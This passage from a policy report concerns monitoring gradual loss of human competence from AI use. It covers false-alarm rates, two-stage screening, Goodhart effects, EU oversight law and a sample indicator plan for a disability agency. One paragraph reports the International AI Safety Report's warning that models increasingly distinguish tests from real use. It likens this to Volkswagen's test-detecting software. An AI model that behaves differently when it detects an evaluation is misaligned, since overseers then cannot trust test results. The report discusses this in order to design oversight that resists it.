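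One of the mistakes that Gee and Greenberg describe, the "latency lacuna", could easily recur with AI. Asbestos diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear, and by the time researchers had proved harm, factories were less dusty and owners could say that the evidence was out of date. AI tools change much faster than factories did, so a supplier can dismiss one three-year study of lost skill after another because the tool studied no longer exists.

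The second is the "pensioners' party fallacy". Workers cited the healthy retired colleagues at the annual party as proof that asbestos was safe, overlooking those it had killed. Even the 1930 study that led to the dust controls examined only current workers, so it probably underestimated the harm. It found disease in a quarter of the workers overall, none of those with under four years' service, and 66 per cent of those with 20 years or more. An agency that tests only its current caseworkers would similarly miss those who had left, and an average score could hide a large loss among those who had used the tool longest.

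All 14 histories concern harms that proved real, so they can't show how often early warnings are wrong. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) tries to fill this gap. In that volume, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms, and agreed about only four. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled. The rest included alarms that never led to regulation.

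The proportion of all warnings that are false may be higher than 4 in 88. The 88 cases were a collection of disputed ones, not a sample of all warnings. To count as a false alarm, a case needed both government action and strong evidence of no harm, which is difficult to obtain. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that an earlier version of the study labelled many uncertain risks "real" on weak grounds, which could hide false alarms.

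A book by the sociologist Allan Mazur gives a very different false alarm rate, 42 per cent. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of the book, Mazur studied 31 warnings about technology, of which 18 proved valid and 13 did not. He took them from a list of warnings that an earlier researcher had chosen because they caused public controversy. This avoids selecting them by outcome, although warnings that cause controversy may not be typical either.

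Mazur found that warnings from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions were more often right than those from officials or campaigners. The amount of press coverage made no difference to how often warnings were right. These findings help in deciding which warnings to check first, but they would have counted against Deane, an official with no medical training.

The swine flu scare of 1976 shows the harm a false alarm can do. After a new strain infected soldiers at a US army base, scientists feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and the government set out to vaccinate the whole population. Officials stopped the program after about 40 million people had been vaccinated, because of a possible link to a rare nerve disease, and the epidemic never came. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of danger, but some officials thought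 that distributing it would then take too long. Hansen and Tickner think the decision was defensible given what people knew, so acting on a false alarm isn't always a bad decision.

### Comparing the cases

Lead time in this table runs from the signal to the harm, except for asbestos, where the harm had already begun.

| Case and signal | Lead time | Response | Fit to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Challenger*: eroded O-rings | About 4 years | NASA kept flying | Good where developers treat uneventful releases as proof of safety |
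| Three Mile Island: a similar failure at another plant | 18 months | Clearer instructions never reached the operators | Good where many organisations share a tool but not their fault reports |
| 737 MAX: the first crash | About 4 months | The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on a fix | Partial: AI developers also check their own work, but most AI regulators never had the FAA's powers |
| Britain before 2008: a large gap for all credit | 4 years or more | Regulators adopted the gap as a guide only after the crisis | Good for measuring whole systems, poor for setting thresholds |
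| Canada, 2017: a large gap by the BIS measure | No crisis within three years | Tighter mortgage rules | A reminder that a successful response can look like a false alarm |
| Oil states: less reliance on taxpayers | Unclear, and some stay democratic | Varies by country | Partial: AI could also replace officials and soldiers |
| Asbestos: an inspector's report of lung injuries | 33 years to the first controls, about 100 to a ban | Weak enforcement | Good for harms that become clear only after the technology has changed |
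| Swine flu, 1976: an outbreak at an army base | No epidemic followed | Mass vaccination | Useful for judging the cost of acting too soon, but slow harms usually leave more time to check |

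## Running a monitoring system and deciding when to act

The credit-to-GDP gap produced more false alarms than correct warnings, mainly because banking crises are rare. Any test for an uncommon problem has this weakness, so an analyst needs to know how likely a warning is to be correct before anyone acts on it.

### How much a warning means

Suppose a regulator screens 1,000 public institutions, 10 per cent of which are losing competence. The screen catches 80 per cent of those and wrongly flags 15 per cent of the rest.

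| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eroding | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Healthy | 135 | 765 | 900 |
| Total | 215 | 785 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 215 flagged institutions, or 37 per cent, are eroding. In general,

share of flagged institutions that are eroding = ps ÷ [ps + (1 − p)f]

where p is the share of all institutions that are eroding, s is the share of those that the screen catches, and f is the false alarm rate. The result depends heavily on p. With the same screen, it is 10 per cent if 2 per cent of institutions are eroding, and 70 per cent if 30 per cent are. Nobody knows the true value of p for AI and institutional competence, so the regulator should calculate the result for several plausible values.

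Adding indicators makes a false alarm more likely. If a healthy institution has 20 independent indicators, each with a 5 per cent false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Lowering each rate to 0.25 per cent reduces that chance to about 5 per cent, but the indicators then miss more real declines. The chance of detecting a decline of two and a half standard deviations in one indicator falls from 80 to 38 per cent.

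The regulator could instead wait until three of the 20 indicators give a warning, which would happen by chance only 7.5 per cent of the time. That figure also assumes that the indicators are independent. If ten of them come from the same staffing records, one hiring freeze could set off all ten, and the ten warnings would be little more evidence than one.

### A cheap screen, then a direct test

The regulator can use the screen to choose where to run a better test, instead of acting on the screen alone. The screen might use existing logs, such as review times and the number of files that trainees decide by hand. In the direct test, staff would work without the tool. Suppose screening an institution costs 1 unit and testing it directly costs 50, and that the direct test catches 90 per cent of eroding institutions and wrongly flags 5 per cent of healthy ones.

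| | Test all 1,000 directly | Screen all, then test the 215 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 50,000 | 11,750 |
| Eroding institutions found | 90 | 72 |
| Healthy institutions wrongly flagged | 45 | about 7 |
| Share of final warnings that are correct | 67% | 91% |

Using both stages costs less than a quarter as much and makes the final warnings far more reliable, but it misses 28 eroding institutions instead of 10. These figures also depend on the two tests' errors being independent. If a change in the law made files harder everywhere, it could slow reviews and lower test scores in a healthy office, and both tests would then wrongly flag that office.

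The regulator should also directly test a random sample of the institutions that the screen did not flag. If the 80 per cent figure is right, about seven in 100 of these would fail, most of them even though they are not eroding. If 20 failed, the screen would probably be missing far more than the regulator thought. The regulator needs this sample to check the 80 per cent figure because there is no list of institutions known to be eroding.

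### One score or several

Leaders often ask for a single number. Averaging several indicators into one reduces random noise, because noise in one indicator partly cancels noise in another, but the average can hide a serious problem in one place.

Suppose an analyst expresses five independent indicators in standard deviations and compares two alarms. One uses the average of the five. The other checks each indicator separately, with a stricter threshold so that both alarms have an overall false alarm rate of about 5 per cent.

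| What has happened | Chance that the average sets off an alarm | Chance that at least one separate indicator does |
|---|---|---|
| All five have worsened by 1 standard deviation | 72% | 38% |
| One has worsened by 2.5, and the others are unchanged | 30% | 59% |

The average is better than separate readings at detecting a slight decline across the whole agency, but it is more likely to miss a large loss in one area. It can also stay the same when competence falls while the backlog improves, which is likely if staff are approving whatever the tool recommends.

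The agency should therefore publish the separate readings and use an average only as an extra alarm. Building a sound composite index takes a lot of work. A handbook from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre sets out ten steps, and the AI Power Disparity Index proposed by Kim and colleagues covers only the first, the theoretical framework.

### What happens when people are judged by an indicator

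The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once authorities use them for control. If the disability agency rewards managers for a high override rate, they can tell staff to change trivial details in correct recommendations. If it rewards long reviews, staff can leave files open. The measures can also become unreliable without any cheating, because managers who move their best people to measured tasks will weaken the unmeasured ones.

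Unannounced tests are harder to prepare for. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests because their software detected the test and turned up the pollution controls. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose this by measuring emissions on the road. The disability agency could run some tests with notice and some without, and compare the results. If an office scores 85 per cent with a week's notice and 65 per cent with none, the lower score is a better guide to how it would cope with a sudden outage.

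Files used to test the AI tool should look like ordinary claims to the tool as well as to the staff. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use.

Another defence is to rotate the measures so that managers can't concentrate on a single one. A new measure has no past results for comparison, however, so the agency could keep a fixed set of test files to track the trend and replace the rest each year. It would have to keep the fixed files strictly secret, because staff who see them twice may remember the answers.

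Having someone outside the agency collect the data removes the easiest ways to raise a score without improving the work, such as leaving out a weak office or choosing easier files. This works less well if the outsider relies on logs that the agency or its supplier can edit. It also helps to pair indicators that are hard to improve at the same time, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers catch and the share of correct recommendations that they reject.

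### What exists now

Several public efforts already monitor AI's effects on society. European Union law uses the term "systemic risk" for some large-scale harms, which partly overlap with structural risks.

| Effort | What it monitors | Who does the work | How often | What follows from a bad reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tracking AI Influence*, a website | Key indicators of AI's influence on the economy, culture and society, plus news | The site's creator | No stated schedule | Nothing specified |
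| Roundups by an author of the gradual disempowerment paper | Notable events and studies | The author, with links from colleagues | Occasionally | Nothing specified |
| Digital Services Act (DSA) | Four kinds of risk from very large platforms and search engines | The companies, then outside auditors | At least once a year | The company must reduce the risk, and the European Commission can fine it up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover |
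| AI Act's rules on systemic risk | Risks from the most advanced general-purpose models | The developers | Throughout a model's life | The developer must reduce the risk, and the Commission can impose fines or restrict the model |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Published evidence on AI's abilities and risks | More than 100 experts | Yearly, with updates in between | None: it makes no policy recommendations |

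*Tracking AI Influence* was built specifically to monitor gradual disempowerment. It gathers a few indicators in one place, but it sets no thresholds, and nobody is required to respond to it.

The roundups collect events instead of measurements. An early one covered Albania's appointment of an AI system as a government minister, British members of parliament using ChatGPT to write speeches, and a $100 million lobbying effort by AI investors. Its author, one of Kulveit's coauthors, predicted that people would quickly get used to such changes and that many small steps would hide the overall change. Recording the steps helps make the overall change visible, and the events can suggest causal pathways. But roundups are most likely to include striking events, so counting them can't show how many government decisions now depend on AI.

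The two European laws have more force. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) compare them and conclude that the older one, the DSA, identifies systemic risk better. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks from illegal content and risks to fundamental rights, elections, public debate, public health and children.

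The AI Act's definition is narrower. A systemic risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, significantly affect the EU market, and be able to spread through products built on them. The Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, names four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

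This definition would probably exclude the loss of competence at the disability agency, because an older or smaller model could cause the same loss. Hacker and colleagues point out that a model can drop out of the category when better ones appear, even if its use and risks haven't changed. They accept that a law may place duties on only some developers, for instance to spare small companies, but argue that it shouldn't define the risk itself so narrowly.

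The DSA lists systemic risks but doesn't define them. Critics cited by Hacker and colleagues say this leaves platforms room to negotiate over what counts as one. The DSA wouldn't cover the disability agency either, since the agency isn't a platform.

The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems cover tools that help decide who gets public benefits. The rules require competent people to oversee these tools, but don't require a test of whether those people could still do the work without the tools. They also don't apply yet, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in *The National Law Review* (2026).

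The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* came out in February and was still current in the autumn, when *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cited it. Its editors also publish shorter updates, such as the *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) on safeguards and risk management. The Safety Report covers two related risks, to jobs and to people's autonomy. It says that losses of autonomy might add up across society until they cause wider harm, but that methods to detect or measure this are lacking.

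Even a careful summary can lose details that matter for monitoring. The Safety Report describes the Polish colonoscopy result as a drop of 6 per cent, but detection fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth. The report also leaves out the Norwegian study that found no clear loss, because it covers only evidence published before December 2025.

The newer Independent International Scientific Panel on AI may eventually fill some of these gaps. Its *Preliminary Report*, which the United Nations published in July 2026, covers subjects including the economy, democracy and human autonomy. The panel plans short briefs on fast-moving issues, and its next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027. As with the Safety Report, governments don't have to act on the panel's findings.

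### Who should hold the data

Most of the data for these indicators belong to organisations that have something to lose from a bad result. An agency's leaders may have staked their reputations on the tool, and the tool's supplier wants the contract renewed. Developers know the most about how people use their models. The Safety Report notes that researchers' limited access to real conversations makes it hard to independently assess AI's effects on users.

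Even accurate data can mislead if the organisation that holds them also chooses the categories. The roundup on gradual disempowerment gives an example from a study by OpenAI and outside researchers of how people use ChatGPT. One category, "self-expression", combined relationships and personal reflection with games and role-play, so its total did not show how often people turn to AI for emotional support. The roundup still describes such studies as extremely valuable.

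If an agency has lost competence, its staff may no longer be able to write a correct answer key, so they could test each other and find nothing wrong. Experienced caseworkers should write the test files and answers while they still work there, and an outside body should keep a copy.

A sensible division of work for the disability agency would be:

- The supplier provides complete logs in a format that others can read, as a condition of its contract.
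- The agency runs the tests and explains unusual results.
- The national audit office chooses the files, keeps the answers and baselines, and publishes the readings.

The audit office should have its own budget for this, because an auditor that depends on the agency for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. It also needs staff who understand benefit claims, whom it may have to borrow from other agencies.

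Medical files can't be made public, but outside researchers could analyse them on a secure system and take away only totals. The DSA already lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks. Caseworkers' individual test scores also need protection, because managers who can see them may use them for discipline, which would give caseworkers a strong reason to share the answers. Managers could instead receive results for each office, while caseworkers privately receive their own.

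### Acting early or waiting

The Safety Report calls the problem of when to act an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, and those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI similarly warns that clear evidence may arrive too late to use. Neither says how strong the evidence should be before governments act. No single threshold would suit every decision, because the evidence needed depends on how burdensome the response is.

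A simple rule is to act when

p × L > C

where p is now the probability that this particular institution is eroding, L is the extra harm that waiting would cause if it is, and C is the cost of acting now. After the screen described above, p is 0.37, so acting makes sense if L is more than 2.7 times C. If regular practice without the tool costs 100,000 a year, waiting would have to risk a loss of at least 270,000. Replacing the tool for 2 million would need a possible loss of 5.4 million. If the direct test confirms the warning, p rises to 0.91 and the second figure falls to 2.2 million.

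An agency can therefore start cheap, reversible measures after a weak warning and wait for a confirmed result before taking expensive ones. The rule is only as reliable as the estimate of L, which is usually a guess. L is larger when the harm can't be undone, which strengthens the case for acting on weak evidence.

C should include the benefits people give up. In *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, Collins (2026) takes the risk seriously but also points to research, going back to a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl, in which statistical prediction outperformed human judgement in some fields. Suppose the agency's tool is wrong on 5 per cent of claims and caseworkers alone are wrong on 12 per cent. Returning a fifth of the agency's 2,000 daily decisions to caseworkers would then cause 28 more wrong decisions a day.

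The agency could avoid most of that harm by having caseworkers decide some claims before they see the tool's recommendation, with a senior colleague settling any disagreement. This takes more staff time but still makes use of the tool's accuracy. Staff may resist it, though, because, as the Safety Report observes, people often delegate work to AI for convenience.

How long the agency can safely wait depends on how long its response takes to work. Training a caseworker takes four years and experienced staff keep leaving, so the agency has to start training replacements while it still has well over the 20 capable caseworkers it needs. Everything will appear to be going well at that point, and a manager who waits for visible trouble will start years too late.

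Sudden failures need a different rule. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) distinguishes risks that strike suddenly, such as a blackout caused by a mistake in an AI-run power grid, from slow erosion, such as growing polarisation on social media. If the disability agency's tool suddenly starts refusing twice as many claims, the duty manager should be able to stop it on that warning alone. A false alarm would delay some letters by a day, whereas waiting for a second test could leave hundreds of people without money. With slow erosion, taking a month to repeat the test usually does little harm.

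The agency should write down its thresholds and responses before the readings arrive. Otherwise, managers who dislike a result can always find a reason to wait for another reading. They should be free to depart from the plan, since it may be wrong, but they should have to publish their reasons.

### A one-page plan for the disability agency

The baselines and thresholds here are invented, and a real agency would need to measure its own.

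| Indicator | Baseline | How often | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers who pass a 20-file test with the tool off | 36 of 40 before the tool arrived | Twice a year | Below 32 | Caseworkers decide one claim in ten before seeing the recommendation. If a repeat test confirms the result, start training new caseworkers |
| Files that each trainee decides by hand and a senior colleague corrects | 75 every three months before the tool arrived | Every three months | Below 50 | Supervisors set files aside for trainees |
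| Planted errors that reviewers reject | 85% when they have six minutes per file | Twice a year, with 90 files each time | Below 75% | Give reviewers fewer files, and make rejecting a recommendation as quick as approving it |
| Refusals that take effect without a full review | 5% before the tool arrived | Monthly | Above 15% | Hold refusal letters until someone has reviewed them |
| Time the agency can work without its supplier, compared with the time needed to replace it | Two weeks, compared with four months | Yearly drill | Any shortfall | Obtain a copy of the tool that the agency can run itself for four months |

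The agency is already past the last threshold, so that response should start immediately. The response to missed errors draws on an experiment described in the Safety Report, in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer of an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

Apart from the drill, the plan produces 20 readings a year. If each had a 5 per cent false alarm rate and they were independent, a healthy agency would again have a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm each year. With a 1 per cent rate, the chance would be 18 per cent. The threshold for planted errors meets the 1 per cent standard, because a result below 75 per cent will occur less than 1 per cent of the time if the true catch rate is still 85 per cent. If the true rate has fallen to 70 per cent, each round has about an 85 per cent chance of detecting the drop.

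When a test result crosses a threshold, the agency starts any inexpensive response at once, but repeats the test within a month before paying for an expensive response. One office keeps working without the tool and takes the same tests, so a fall in scores at every office suggests a cause other than AI. The audit office publishes each result, and the agency's director has 30 days to reply publicly.

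The testing workload is manageable. Testing 40 caseworkers on 20 files each, twice a year, means 1,600 files. At half an hour per file, that would take 800 hours, or roughly half of one person's working year. If the first four indicators stay within their thresholds for three years while the tool handles most claims, the audit office can halve the testing.
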